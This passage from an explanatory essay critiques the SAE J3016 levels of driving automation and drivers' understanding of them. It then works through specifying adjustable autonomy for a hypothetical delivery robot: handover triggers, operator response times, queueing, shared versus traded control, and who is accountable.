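These caveats come from the April 2021 edition, which SAE prepared with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Work on their next version began in August 2023. In October 2025 the 2021 edition was still the published version, marked for revision, and Kim and colleagues treat it as current in their January 2026 review.

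### Why people read the numbers as a ladder

Kim and colleagues discuss a 2020 critique by Stayton and Stilgoe, two social researchers who had spent three years interviewing and working with developers of self-driving cars. Stayton and Stilgoe argued that people misuse the levels because of how SAE designed them. Numbers from 0 to 5 suggest progress towards 5, even if the standard treats them as names rather than ranks. They noticed that people in the field were surprised to learn that Level 3 might be harder to engineer than Level 4, so those people must have taken the numbers as an order of difficulty.

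They also think the SAE levels influence which technologies companies develop. Better sensors and more computing power move a car up the scale, while detailed maps, connected vehicles and adapted roads may be just as useful but get less attention. This claim is harder to establish, because companies already had a strong reason to want driverless cars before SAE defined its levels, since a taxi company without drivers saves their wages.

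Stayton and Stilgoe also object that the scale has no place for cooperation. J3016 assigns steering either to the driver or to the system. In shared control, as de Winter and colleagues describe it, both act on the steering wheel at once. SAE excludes lane-keeping assistance that intervenes only for a moment. A wheel that continuously guided the driver's hands would fit Level 1 awkwardly, because neither the driver nor the system would be steering alone.

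Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, add that even Levels 1 and 2 don't divide the work cleanly between driver and system. The driver has to respond to a pedestrian who steps into the road, but can only do so by braking or steering, which the summary table assigns to the system. Reading J3016 carefully doesn't resolve this overlap, so the fault lies in the standard.

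The complaint about operating conditions is less clear-cut. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on separate tracks at Heathrow Airport were both Level 4, although they had little in common. SAE can reply that nobody should have described either by its level alone. But its standard deliberately gives less detail about operating domains than about roles, and a level number is easier to repeat than a list of conditions. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) reports that a separate international standard for describing operating domains was close to completion.

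Stayton and Stilgoe also object to calling a car "Level 4" when it is being tested with a safety driver behind the wheel. They argue that, by SAE's own definitions, such a car can be no higher than Level 3. Their argument conflicts with the 2021 edition of the standard, published a year later, which classifies a test car by the level the manufacturer intends for the finished product, even if a test driver must supervise it.

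SAE is right that, under its definition, "Level 4" describes the car a company hopes to sell later. But the critics are right that the public needs to know more than that. A prototype's safety depends on whether the person in the seat is paying attention, as the fatal crash of Uber's test car showed, and the label gives pedestrians no information about that person.

### When the driver does not respond

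In 2019 Sheridan, who helped devise the ten-level scale, and Inagaki pointed out a gap in Level 3. At this level, the system asks the driver to take over and disengages an appropriate time later. A driver who misses the request, misunderstands the situation or feels unable to cope with it may never respond, and if the system disengages anyway, nobody is driving.

They used the ten-level scale to list other ways of making the request and compared the expected value of each. Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over, *a* the benefit when that happens, *b* the benefit when the car brings itself to a safe stop, and *c* the cost when nobody is driving. If the car disengages after a fixed time in any case, the expected value is

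*U*₁ = *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

If the car keeps driving until it detects that the driver has taken over, and otherwise stops itself, the expected value is

*U*₂ = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

*U*₂ − *U*₁ is (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), so the car that waits for the driver is better whenever its own attempt to stop is better than having nobody in charge. This is true regardless of how well drivers perform when they take over.

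A third design lets the driver refuse to take over. The car stops itself after a refusal, but disengages if it gets no answer. Suppose 1,000 drivers receive a request, 950 take over, 30 would refuse if they could, and 20 don't react. Nobody is driving in 50 of the cars with the fixed time limit, in 20 of the cars that accept a refusal, and in none of the cars that wait.

Inagaki and Sheridan also considered a car that slows down while it asks the driver to take over. Slowing down gives drivers more time, so more of them take over, which helps in the first and third designs. In a car that waits, it helps only if drivers handle the emergency better than the car would, because each extra takeover replaces a stop the car would have made by itself.

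Their result depends on the car still being able to stop safely. A car that has lost its cameras may do little better than one with nobody driving, and a car that could always stop safely would meet the main condition for Level 4. Inagaki and Sheridan concluded that a level was missing between 3 and 4, or that SAE should redefine Level 3 so that the car continues if the driver doesn't respond.

The 2021 edition partly fills the gap. SAE allows a Level 4 highway feature to alert the person before the highway ends and to stop by itself if the person is asleep. SAE also notes that a Level 3 car may have a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on, but it treats this strategy as outside the scope of the levels and does not require it. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the level number whether a Level 3 car will stop if its driver fails to respond.

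Felts, in *Bryan Reimer Argues Against "Level 3" Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that Reimer, a researcher at MIT, expects Level 3's frequent handovers to be dangerous and confusing and wants companies to go straight from Level 2 to Level 4. Skipping Level 3 would remove the problem of drivers failing to respond when the car asks them to take over, but it would leave them with Level 2, where they have to notice the need to intervene without being asked.

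### What the categories are for

These objections do not show that engineers and lawmakers could do without shared categories. A law that lets people read a newspaper behind the wheel must specify which cars it applies to, and "cars with advanced automation" would be too vague. SAE intends the levels, among other things, to help lawmakers define what a rule covers and to give engineers a framework for the detailed requirements that J3016 does not contain.

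In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interview about the latest edition of J3016, a contributor to that edition compares the standard to a constitution. Other SAE groups write more specific definitions that must be consistent with it. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, argues that the shared terms first helped engineers learn from one another and that the standard later expanded to recognise human roles.

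Policymakers' use of the levels fits this defence. Kim and colleagues held a three-hour workshop with seven experts from universities, government bodies and the car industry. They found that policymakers explain automation to the public in terms of levels, but switch to specific features and requirements when they draft regulations. Carmakers do much the same internally, using a level to set the rough goal for a new model before their engineers work from a list of features. Seven people are too few to establish how common this is, but a classification that isn't a design guide ought to be used this way.

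Kim and colleagues also excuse the public's confusion on the grounds that SAE wrote J3016 for experts, not a general audience. But one of the standard's guiding principles is that it should be useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". If drivers misunderstand the levels, the standard has missed one of its own aims.

### What drivers understand

The most detailed test of this comes from MIT's AgeLab and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports. In *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues surveyed 292 licensed drivers online in July 2018. Of these, 111 read SAE's names and definitions, and 181 read simpler ones the researchers had written. For each type of automation, people ticked which of four tasks they would perform themselves: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. They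 earned a point for each task they correctly ticked or left blank.

The researchers tried up to three new names for each type and compared SAE's name with the best of them, or with the average where the name had stayed the same.

| SAE name | New name | Score for new name (out of 4) | Which did people understand better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Intervention Technology | 3.05 | SAE's |
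| 1, Driver Assistance | Assisted Driving | 3.52 | The new one |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Supervised Driving | 2.6 | No significant difference |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Self-Driving Test Vehicle | 2.5 | The new one |
| 4, High Driving Automation | Conditional Self-Driving | 1.62 | SAE's |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Driverless | 3.06 | No significant difference |

Neither set of names did better than the other. The average score was 2.77, while ticking boxes at random would give 2. Seppelt and colleagues' longer white paper reports the same averages as scores out of five, which would make them look worse. People did best near the ends of the automation scale, scoring above 3 for "No Driving Automation", "Assisted Driving" and "Driverless".

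The question itself may partly explain the low score for "Conditional Self-Driving". The definition described a car that drives itself in limited conditions, such as on highways, and the correct answer was that the person performs none of the four tasks. Someone who thought about the drive home from the highway would reasonably have ticked all of them. The errors about "Intervention Technology" (features such as emergency braking) are more worrying, because the person still performs all four tasks, yet people left out nearly one task in four on average.

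The comparison of names is also imperfect because people who read the two definitions were answering questions about different jobs. A "Self-Driving Test Vehicle" has a professional supervising a prototype, whereas SAE's Level 3 is a product for ordinary drivers. The respondents were about 62 years old on average, and the researchers recruited them through MIT websites, so the sample doesn't represent drivers in general.

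More recent figures suggest that many people overestimate what the cars on sale can do. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study, which shares a co-author with their paper, in which 92% of consumers in Europe thought that many different carmakers already had self-driving cars on sale, although no Level 3 car had yet reached the market there. The figure may partly reflect how people use the term, since a driver who calls a Level 2 car "self-driving" may still know that somebody has to watch the road.

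Product names probably contribute to the confusion. The same study found that drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist". In a 2019 analysis that Kim and colleagues also cite, four out of ten vehicles had "pilot" in the name of a Level 2 function. Kim and colleagues found that owners' manuals for Level 2 systems from Tesla, Ford, Cadillac and others used brand names and left out the SAE levels. A driver may therefore see the level in an advertisement but not find it in the manual.

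None of this isolates the effect of the levels. That would require comparing how drivers who had learned a car's level and similar drivers who hadn't behaved on the road. In a letter to SAE, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), whose members make nearly 99% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States, nevertheless complained of persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers over the difference between Level 2 and Levels 3 to 5. It asked about clearer supporting material or changes to J3016, but didn't mention the names that its members give their products.

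Specialists have trouble with the levels too. Kim and colleagues give lane-keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, although J3016 explicitly excludes it from the levels. They seem to mean lane centring, which steers continuously. Car buyers can hardly be expected to distinguish the two features if reviewers of the standard can confuse them.

The familiar summary table is one source of confusion. Seppelt and colleagues count five duties for a driver at Level 0: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, monitoring the vehicle, and responding in an emergency. Level 2 removes the first two but adds monitoring the automation, responding to its messages, and deciding when to use it, for a total of six. A longer table in J3016 does list supervising the system and deciding when to engage it among the driver's duties, but the short, widely reproduced table leaves most of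 this out.

### Other names for the same cars

Seppelt and colleagues concluded that six categories were too many for most drivers, and proposed two. "Driving" covers technology that needs a driver in the seat, and "riding" covers cars that can operate without one. Companies and researchers have made several other proposals, and Warg and colleagues describe three: the software company Zenseact's split between supervised and unsupervised functions, four modes from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, and Mobileye's categories, which depend on what drivers do with their eyes and hands. BASt, the German institute behind one of the 2013 schemes, now recommends three modes for explaining automation to the public.

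| Proposal | What it tells the driver | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Driving or riding | Whether the car needs a driver | Whether a driver may look away until the car asks for help |
| Supervised or unsupervised | Whether to watch the road | Whether an unsupervised car may still ask the person to take over |
| Assisted, automated or autonomous (BASt) | Who is responsible, and whether to respond to requests | What the car does if nobody responds |
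| Driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation or vehicle testing (Koopman) | Whether to drive, watch or ride, and whether the car is a prototype | Any arrangement like Level 3, where the person may look away but must stay available |
| Eyes on or off, hands on or off, driver or no driver (Mobileye) | Where to keep the eyes and hands | How quickly the person must act when the situation changes |

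The two-word schemes are easy to remember because they leave out the difficult intermediate cases. The MIT scheme counts a Level 3 car as "driving", which is safe to tell owners but gives them no reason to pay for Level 3. A Level 4 feature that works only on highways is harder to classify. The person in the driver's seat may sleep on the highway but has to drive after leaving it, so one trip includes both riding and driving.

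Koopman's testing mode addresses the complaint about "Level 4" prototypes because it makes clear to the public that a trained person is there in case the car does something dangerous. His scheme also includes a judgement about safety, which SAE avoids. He would limit supervised automation to lane keeping and speed control on highways, because he thinks ordinary drivers cannot be relied on to intervene when a car makes a mistake while turning at an intersection. A regulator could use that limit as a rule, but someone who disagrees with it would find the category hard to use.

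Mobileye's scheme gives the clearest instructions. It meets Inagaki and Sheridan's objection by definition, because a car qualifies for "eyes off" only if it can bring itself to a safe stop when the driver doesn't resume driving. Mobileye also provides for a person, in the car or working remotely, to help a stopped car that is blocking traffic, for example because it couldn't interpret a police officer's signal. A weakness is that "hands off" may sound like permission to relax, when the driver of an eyes-on, hands-off car has to be as alert as one with hands on the wheel.

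Every name in the table leaves out where the feature works. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a detailed version for experts that describes the system's abilities and operating domain separately from the human's role. The public would see only four modes: manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation. Separate descriptions suit the way people already think about these cars. In one user study, people talked about how the traffic, the car's abilities and their own tasks depended on each other. The four public modes are less convincing, because a driver would presumably have to watch the road in both assisted driving and supervised automation, and using two names for the same duty risks adding to the confusion the modes are meant to reduce.

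It is also unclear whether any of the replacements works better than the levels. The MIT researchers arrived at "driving" and "riding" after their survey of six categories, which did not test those two words. A useful test would put drivers in a simulator with one set of names on the dashboard, change the mode during the trip, and record whether they watched the road when required and how they responded to an alert to take over.

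## How to specify adjustable autonomy without relying on levels

Drivers can learn from clear names what to do in each mode, but the names don't describe how the machine changes modes. An instruction such as "drop to level 2" doesn't specify which function is transferred, who takes it over or whether that person is ready. For adjustable autonomy to keep people in control, designers have to settle these points separately for each function.

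A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels along pavements while a remote operator oversees a fleet. The robot's work has four functions: choosing the route, driving along the pavement, deciding when to cross a road, and opening the locker for the customer. For each function, the robot can act alone, propose an action and wait for approval, or leave the function to the operator, which gives 3⁴, or 81, configurations.

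Suppose an engineer scores the three allocations 2, 1 and 0 and adds the scores to get a level from 0 to 8. Level 4 then covers 19 different configurations. In one, the robot chooses the route and drives by itself, while the operator handles crossings and the locker. In another, the robot crosses roads and opens the locker by itself, while the operator plans the route and steers. An operator who hears "go to level 4" doesn't know whether to watch the traffic or take the joystick.

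Johnson and colleagues say the main difficulty of adjustable autonomy is deciding what to adjust and when, which is harder because designers can't easily predict how a change will affect the rest of the system. If the robot starts choosing the route, for example, the operator no longer knows which crossings are coming and will get requests for help from junctions they have never seen.

### What can change

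In a 2004 chapter, *Dimensions of Adjustable Autonomy and Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, Bradshaw and colleagues separate what a machine is able to do from what rules permit or oblige it to do. This gives designers four things they can adjust separately. They can improve the delivery robot's capabilities with a better camera, make more actions possible by having someone unlock a gate on its route, permit it to cross roads alone, or oblige it to report each crossing.

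In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) also ask who makes a change in autonomy (the human, the machine or either), whether control moves gradually or in steps, whether the purpose is to prevent a problem or correct one, and whether the change happens during design or operation. If only the operator can make the change, they need enough information to know when to make it, but if the machine can make it too, somebody has to program the conditions.

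A recent software tool shows what happens when a developer tries to fit such choices onto one scale. Grabowski (2026), in *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine*, describes a program in which AI agents write specifications and code, while automatic checks block any mismatch between the two. Grabowski first planned a single ladder of autonomy levels, then found while building the tool that users delegate three different things. The tool now has three switches:

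- **Reviewing drafts.** The human reviews a draft specification alone, or sees an AI reviewer's comments first, or lets the AI reviewer save minor changes when its confidence is at least 0.6.
- **Accepting breaking changes.** The AI reviewer may or may not accept certain changes to something that other parts of the software rely on. It can do so only after tests show that those parts have adapted, and the human can overrule it afterwards.
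- **Deciding what each part is for.** The human decides, or an agent decides and leaves larger questions to the human, or an agent decides and the AI reviewer answers the larger questions too.

In Grabowski's tool, permission to accept breaking changes doesn't let a reviewer save minor drafts, because the switches affect different changes at different points in the work.

The switches, combined with two ways of starting a project, give 18 configurations. For each one, Grabowski lists when the tool asks the human, which may be before or only after it acts. Only six different timings appear across the 18 configurations, because some switches have no effect in some positions. Grabowski tried the tool on small programming tasks, so these three switches may not suit other software. But the case shows how a developer can start with a scale of levels and then discover that the levels don't form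 a single order.

### What to write down for each function

The table below lists answers to the necessary questions for one of the delivery robot's functions, deciding when to cross a road. Designers would need a similar table for each of the other three.

| Question | Answer for crossing a road |
|---|---|
| Who can do it? | The robot, at crossings with working signals; the operator, with live video in both directions |
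| Who may do it? | The robot, at crossings on an approved list; a trained operator, at any crossing |
| Who can start or block a change? | The robot can ask for help. The operator can take over at any time, and the robot can't take the decision back unless the operator agrees |
| What triggers a change? | The robot can't read the signal, or its confidence that the road is clear falls below a set value |
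| How long may the change take? | The operator must accept before the robot has to brake for the kerb |
| What must each party see? | The operator: the road, the reason for the request and the time left. The robot: whether the operator has accepted and whether the connection works |
| What must each party be able to predict? | The operator: that the robot will stop at the kerb if nobody accepts. The robot: that an operator who accepts will stay until it reaches the far side |
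| How can each party direct the other? | The operator can order "go", "wait" or "turn back". The robot can refuse "go" if it detects a moving vehicle |
| What is the safe state if the transfer fails? | Before the kerb: stop without blocking the wheelchair ramp. On the road: continue to the far side |

An interdependence analysis table gives the first answer and shows much of what the parties must see, predict and direct. The other answers concern rules and timing, which the table's colours don't show. The safe state needs two entries because stopping is safe on the pavement but not in the middle of the road.

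*Specifying the Delegated-AutonomyBoundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) offers a template that sorts an AI agent's actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose and those it may never take. In the paper's example, an agent that helps hospital staff discharge patients may read a patient's chart on its own and draft instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may never sign the discharge order. The template also requires explicit conditions for stopping, such as chart data still missing after two hours, because an agent without them may keep trying. Two experienced practitioners advised on the template, but nobody has yet tested it on a working system.

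When a person is guiding the robot over a road, the robot should not take the decision back on its own. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) includes this rule in a mathematical model. Authority passes from the human to the machine only if both agree, but the human can override the machine without its agreement.

The model also accounts for how likely the human is to intervene. The machine keeps control until the expected advantage of human control reaches a base threshold divided by the human's propensity to override. Halving this propensity doubles the required advantage, so a failing machine stays in control for longer when the operator is tired or trusting. Designers therefore need to know how often operators override in time, because the right to override is weak protection by itself.

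### Choosing the trigger

A change in autonomy that the machine starts itself needs an especially precise trigger. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) recommends that operating plans state the conditions for such changes. In its example, an unreliable drone near civilians would shift to a lower level of autonomy. The drone might do this by handing back control, which is safe only if somebody is ready to take over.

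In *Teaming With Technology*, Jessica Johnson (2025), who is not the Johnson of coactive design, combined 35 studies of automation that changes during operation. People with such automation had a lower workload than people with fixed automation or none, by about 0.50 standard deviations. Task performance was better by 0.35, and measures related to safety by 0.30. Triggers based on the operator's state, such as signs of overload, worked best, followed by triggers based on events. Triggers based on the operator's performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, and in some experiments they made people more tired and anxious, perhaps because the machine took over whenever their performance slipped.

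These averages are a weak basis for choosing adjustable over fixed automation, because the comparison group also includes people who worked with no automation. The three estimates also have confidence intervals of exactly the same width, which would be a strange coincidence for outcomes measured by different sets of studies. The ranking of triggers is still a useful guide to which ones a designer should test first. For the delivery robot, an unreadable signal is an event, and operators can easily understand why it leads to a request.

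Designers also have to set the threshold for a trigger. *Assured autonomy* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between missed problems, false alarms, delay and the work of reviewing requests. Suppose the robots make 1,000 crossings a day and would misjudge 10 of them. With a cautious threshold, they ask for help 200 times, and those requests include 9 of the 10. With a less cautious one, they ask 40 times and include 6. If each request takes two minutes, the cautious threshold uses an extra 5 hours and 20 minutes of operator time a day to flag three more errors. That may well be justified at a busy road, but somebody should make the choice deliberately and record it.

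### Can the operator answer in time?

Suppose the robot detects 12 metres before the kerb that it can't read the signal. At 1.5 metres per second, it will reach the kerb in 8 seconds. An operator who needs 10 seconds to open the request, look both ways and decide can't be the safeguard, however skilled and willing they are. At 1 metre per second, the operator has 12 seconds, which is enough.

The real deadline comes a little sooner because the robot needs room to brake. If it slows by 1 metre per second every second, it needs about 1.1 metres to stop from full speed, which leaves about 7 seconds for an answer. At the lower speed it needs half a metre, which leaves 11.5 seconds. The robot can gain this time by slowing down only when it sends a request, which adds 4 seconds to the last 12 metres.

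Ten seconds also has to be a time that nearly all operators can meet. If it is only an average, many answers will take longer, and some will miss even the later deadline. *SecODD* (2026), which adapts operational design domains to automated cyber defence, offers a way to express this. It defines the probability of intervention as

*P* = Pr[qualified override within *τ* | *s*, *t*],

where *τ* is the time allowed, *s* the state the system is in and *t* the moment in question. An organisation can estimate *P* from its records of how fast staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override channel was working, and whether qualified people were on call.

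The delivery company could require *P* to be at least 99% for a 7-second deadline wherever the operator is the safeguard. If *P* is only 60% at night according to the logs, the company can't count on the operator as a safeguard then. A high *P* wouldn't guarantee a correct intervention, since it measures only whether a qualified person intervenes in time. The remote agent who gave the Waymo in Austin a wrong answer about a school bus would have counted as available.

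### One operator and a large fleet

An operator can also be too busy to answer. Suppose a large fleet sends one operator 24 requests an hour, and each takes 2 minutes on average. The operator is busy only 80% of the time, but requests wait an average of 8 minutes before the operator turns to them.

This figure assumes that requests arrive at random, that handling times are exponentially distributed (most are short and a few are very long), and that the operator takes requests from one queue in order of arrival. Under these assumptions, the average wait in the long run is

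*W* = *ρ* / (*μ* − *λ*),

where *λ* is the number of requests per hour, *μ* the number the operator could handle per hour without a break, and *ρ* = *λ*/*μ* the share of time the operator is busy. With 24 requests and a capacity of 30, *W* is 0.8/6 hours, or 8 minutes.

| Requests per hour | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 28.8 | 96% | 48 minutes |

A 20% increase in requests makes the wait six times as long. Under the same assumptions, a second operator who shares the queue would cut the 48-minute wait to about 36 seconds, which is still far too long for a robot that reaches the kerb in 8 seconds.

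So the robot has to stop by itself, and the operator's job is to get it moving again. A company that gives the operator this role can accept a wait of 36 seconds, and perhaps several minutes. If the company expects the operator to prevent accidents, it needs someone who is already watching when the request arrives.

The calculation would overestimate how much the queue grows in a small fleet, because a waiting robot sends no new requests. It can greatly underestimate the wait when requests share a cause, as in the taxi backlog during San Francisco's power cut. A specification should therefore limit the number of robots that may wait at once and define what happens at the limit, for instance that no more robots leave the depot.

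### Taking turns or steering together

At the kerb, the operator and the robot take turns, which is traded control. When driving along the pavement, they could instead share control by acting at the same time. De Winter and colleagues debate this choice for cars, with Abbink arguing for shared control, de Winter arguing for traded control, and Petermeijer looking for a resolution.

Abbink favours haptic shared control, in which the automation gently pushes on the steering wheel. The driver can follow or resist a push without switching the system off. In a 2008 simulator study, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who were sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed over the steering left the road.

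De Winter replies that such failures are rare, and that drivers who are kept involved can still make mistakes. He uses results from another simulator study to estimate the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies that require sudden steering, assuming the automation steers correctly in 99% of them and into danger in the rest. He estimates 10 collisions when the automation steers alone, 55 when it guides the driver strongly and 228 when it does so weakly. Shared control may also lead people to drive faster. In one simulator study, drivers averaged 113.3 kilometres an hour with guidance on the steering wheel and 105.7 without it.

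Both sides choose evidence that suits them. The 2008 study staged the failure for which shared control is most useful, and de Winter's estimate depends on automation that works almost every time. For Petermeijer, the choice between shared and traded control depends on the time available. If the surroundings are simple enough for the automation to warn early, people make few mistakes when they take over, so traded control works well, especially if the car can also bring itself to safety. If trouble can come suddenly, a driver who is already steering can respond faster. This is plausible, but Petermeijer calls the performance curves behind it hypothetical, and few experiments have compared the two methods directly.

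One test-track study compared traded and shared control using the same automation, which it set on a path uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers under traded control switched the automation off by taking over, while those under shared control left it on and corrected the path against the push of the wheel. Drivers preferred shared control, although the push could be annoying.

Shared control needs different entries in the specification. It has no moment of transfer, so it needs no transfer deadline, but the designer has to state how hard the person and the system can each push on the controls, whose input prevails when they conflict, and how the person can tell that the system is on, since a light push may be impossible to feel. The delivery robot's operator is some distance away, and a push that arrived half a second late would be misleading. The robot could instead blend the operator's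 joystick commands with its own obstacle avoidance, but the operator would then need to see when the robot had altered a command.

### A level as a set of actions

Some researchers keep the word "level" but define it in a way that a computer can check. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, treat each level as a version of the design, defined by the actions that the automation may control. (HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and computers jointly control physical equipment.) They then ask whether controlling those actions lets the automation keep the system safe, given how people behave.

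Their example is a car that follows another on a single-lane road. The driver is a simulation, built on a psychological model of perception and decision. The method has three steps:

1. A learning algorithm presents the simulated driver with sequences of distances to the car in front and records the responses. From these it builds a simpler model of the driver, with 13 states and 52 transitions between them.
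2. The researchers set up a game. The automation chooses from its own set of actions, and the driver, the car in front and sensor errors supply everything it can't control.
3. A program searches for a winning strategy, which keeps the system out of unsafe states whatever the other players do. In symbols, the goal is ∀□¬*bad*: in every possible course of events, at every moment, nothing bad happens.

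If no winning strategy exists, the designers give the automation more actions or improve the model of the driver.

In the example, the controller has three modes. It accepts the driver's acceleration when there is no hazard, warns the driver when the risk is low, and brakes when the risk is high. It switches modes at thresholds for the gap to the car in front and the time until a collision. This is close to a full specification for one function, since it includes the actions and the conditions for each change and for changing back.

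Like the four-stage profiles, levels defined as sets can only sometimes be ranked. Automation that may warn and brake ranks above automation that may only warn, but it can't be ranked against automation that may warn and steer.

Giving the automation extra actions never makes the game harder to win as long as the driver behaves as before, because the automation can leave those actions unused. But a driver who knows that the car will brake may follow more closely, just as drivers with steering guidance went faster. Designers therefore need to learn the driver's behaviour again for every set of actions, or the proof of safety will be based on how the driver behaved before the change.

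Hajnorouzi and colleagues present the work as a feasibility study. They did not test it with human drivers, and in their example they did not use their procedure for correcting the driver model. In their printed sample of the simulation, the car's acceleration differs from the one the driver chose in two of the three steps that stay in the mode that accepts the driver's choice. The timing of the records may explain the difference, but anyone who audits control needs to know whose command the car carried out.

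### Who answers for the outcome

A transfer of control can work and still leave nobody responsible for what follows. Methnani and colleagues argue that designing for adjustable autonomy helps meet both conditions of meaningful human control: responsiveness to human reasons and traceability to responsible people. The designer has to define everyone's role in advance to decide who can take over, and give that person the right information to make the takeover work. The recipient must be capable, available and authorised, and the design must allow for a person who doesn't respond.

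Methnani and colleagues' main example is a credit card that Apple offered with Goldman Sachs. Some applicants complained that the algorithm gave men much higher credit limits than their wives. Apple's representatives could say only that an algorithm had made the decision, and applicants had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator did not find unlawful discrimination, but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints. Methnani and colleagues would have given a named person enough access to explain a disputed decision and enough authority to take it over.

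This would have helped the applicants, but most of the benefit comes from assigning responsibility, not from adjustable autonomy itself. A company can build a machine that constantly changes modes without recording who is responsible for any of them. Methnani and colleagues therefore claim too much when they say that adjustable autonomy ensures meaningful human control. The written specification is what supports control, if the company follows it.

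Verhagen (2024) describes a method for testing traceability in teams of people and firefighting robots. It measures traceability from people's responses during and after simulations, then uses interviews to find the reasons. This can reveal an operator who is formally responsible but doesn't understand what the robot did.

For the delivery robot, the specification should also name the people who set the speed, the trigger threshold and the number of operators. If a robot with no automatic stop rolls into the road because the operator needed 10 seconds and had 8, the log will show the operator as the last person involved, but the person who approved a speed of 1.5 metres per second made it impossible for the operator to respond in time.

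### Keeping the specification usable

A full specification is long. The delivery robot has 81 configurations and therefore 6,480 possible changes from one to another (81 × 80). Designers can shorten it by describing each function separately. Each of the four functions has three possible allocations and therefore six possible changes, which makes 24 changes in total. But this works only if the functions don't affect one another, and they often do. For example, an operator who is steering one robot along a pavement can't also check the crossing for another.

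A long specification is also hard to learn. De Winter and colleagues list mode errors, in which a person does something that would be right in another mode, among the pitfalls of automation. These errors are more likely when a machine has many modes and can switch between them by itself. An operator with 81 configurations would find them hard to learn and would be at greater risk of mode errors.

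A company could therefore test a few configurations thoroughly, give them plain names and block the rest.

| Name on the operator's screen | Route | Pavement driving | Road crossing | Locker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Ask before crossing | Robot | Robot | Robot proposes, operator approves | Robot |
| Remote driving | Operator | Operator | Operator | Robot |

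Adding a stopped state makes four conditions with only 12 possible changes between them, so the company can test every change. Each name refers to a complete table like the one for crossing a road. Operators learn the names, engineers and auditors use the tables, and the screen shows the reason whenever the name changes.

Designers in other fields have made similar short lists. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) proposes five patterns, because suitable control depends on the setting and on the people and machines available. *SecODD* has four states, numbered 0 to 3: the system advises, takes reversible actions, takes high-impact actions that people review afterwards, or halts (state 3). Anyone who reads the numbers as levels of autonomy will mistake the halt for the most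 autonomous state, which is a good reason to show the states' names on the screen.

A short list of configurations can become as rigid as the airline policies that pilots outgrew. An operator may want to steer around a hole while the robot keeps choosing the route, but none of the three configurations allows this. The company could let operators take over any single function when the robot is moving at walking pace or slower, and log each case. If one combination keeps appearing in the log, engineers can test it and name it.

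Temporary exceptions need rules too. In Grabowski's tool, an agent can request permission to depart from a rule, but only a human can grant it, and each exception has a named owner and an expiry date. Once an exception expires, it blocks further work until somebody renews or resolves it. A delivery manager could use the same method to remove a crossing from the approved list during road works, or to add one for a week.

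If the robot logs the trigger, the time of each request, the person who accepted it and the result, auditors can compare a sample of real transfers with the tables instead of reading every page each time. They also need to know when the tables are out of date. Arora and colleagues require new tests of permissions and of the conditions for calling a human whenever developers replace an agent's underlying model, because a more accurate model may still request help at the wrong times.

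Many systems need a much less detailed specification than this. Arora and colleagues scale their specification with the risk, and have developers first justify using an agent at all. In one of their examples, a proposed code-review agent fails this test because a simpler program that comments on each change would do. A robot that carries towels along a hotel corridor at a slow walking pace may need only a one-page specification.

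### Where a level still helps

Someone outside the company may need the answer to only one question, and a level can provide it if everyone agrees on the question. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) interprets the SAE scale this way, distinguishing Level 3 from Level 4 by who is responsible for the fallback rather than by how well the car drives.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the SAE levels to company software and gives each one a verifiable criterion. At its Level 3, the software handles low-risk and moderate-risk actions without continuous supervision and refers cases outside its domain to people. An organisation can claim this level only if its operation is large enough to handle these referrals. Claiming Level 3 therefore includes a commitment about staffing, which the older scales left out.

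A city council that licenses delivery robots could label those that can stay safe without an operator. Residents would learn little from the label about how the robots choose routes or open lockers, but they would know whether a lost connection is dangerous. The council could test a robot by cutting its connection 12 metres from a kerb, and again when it is halfway across the road.
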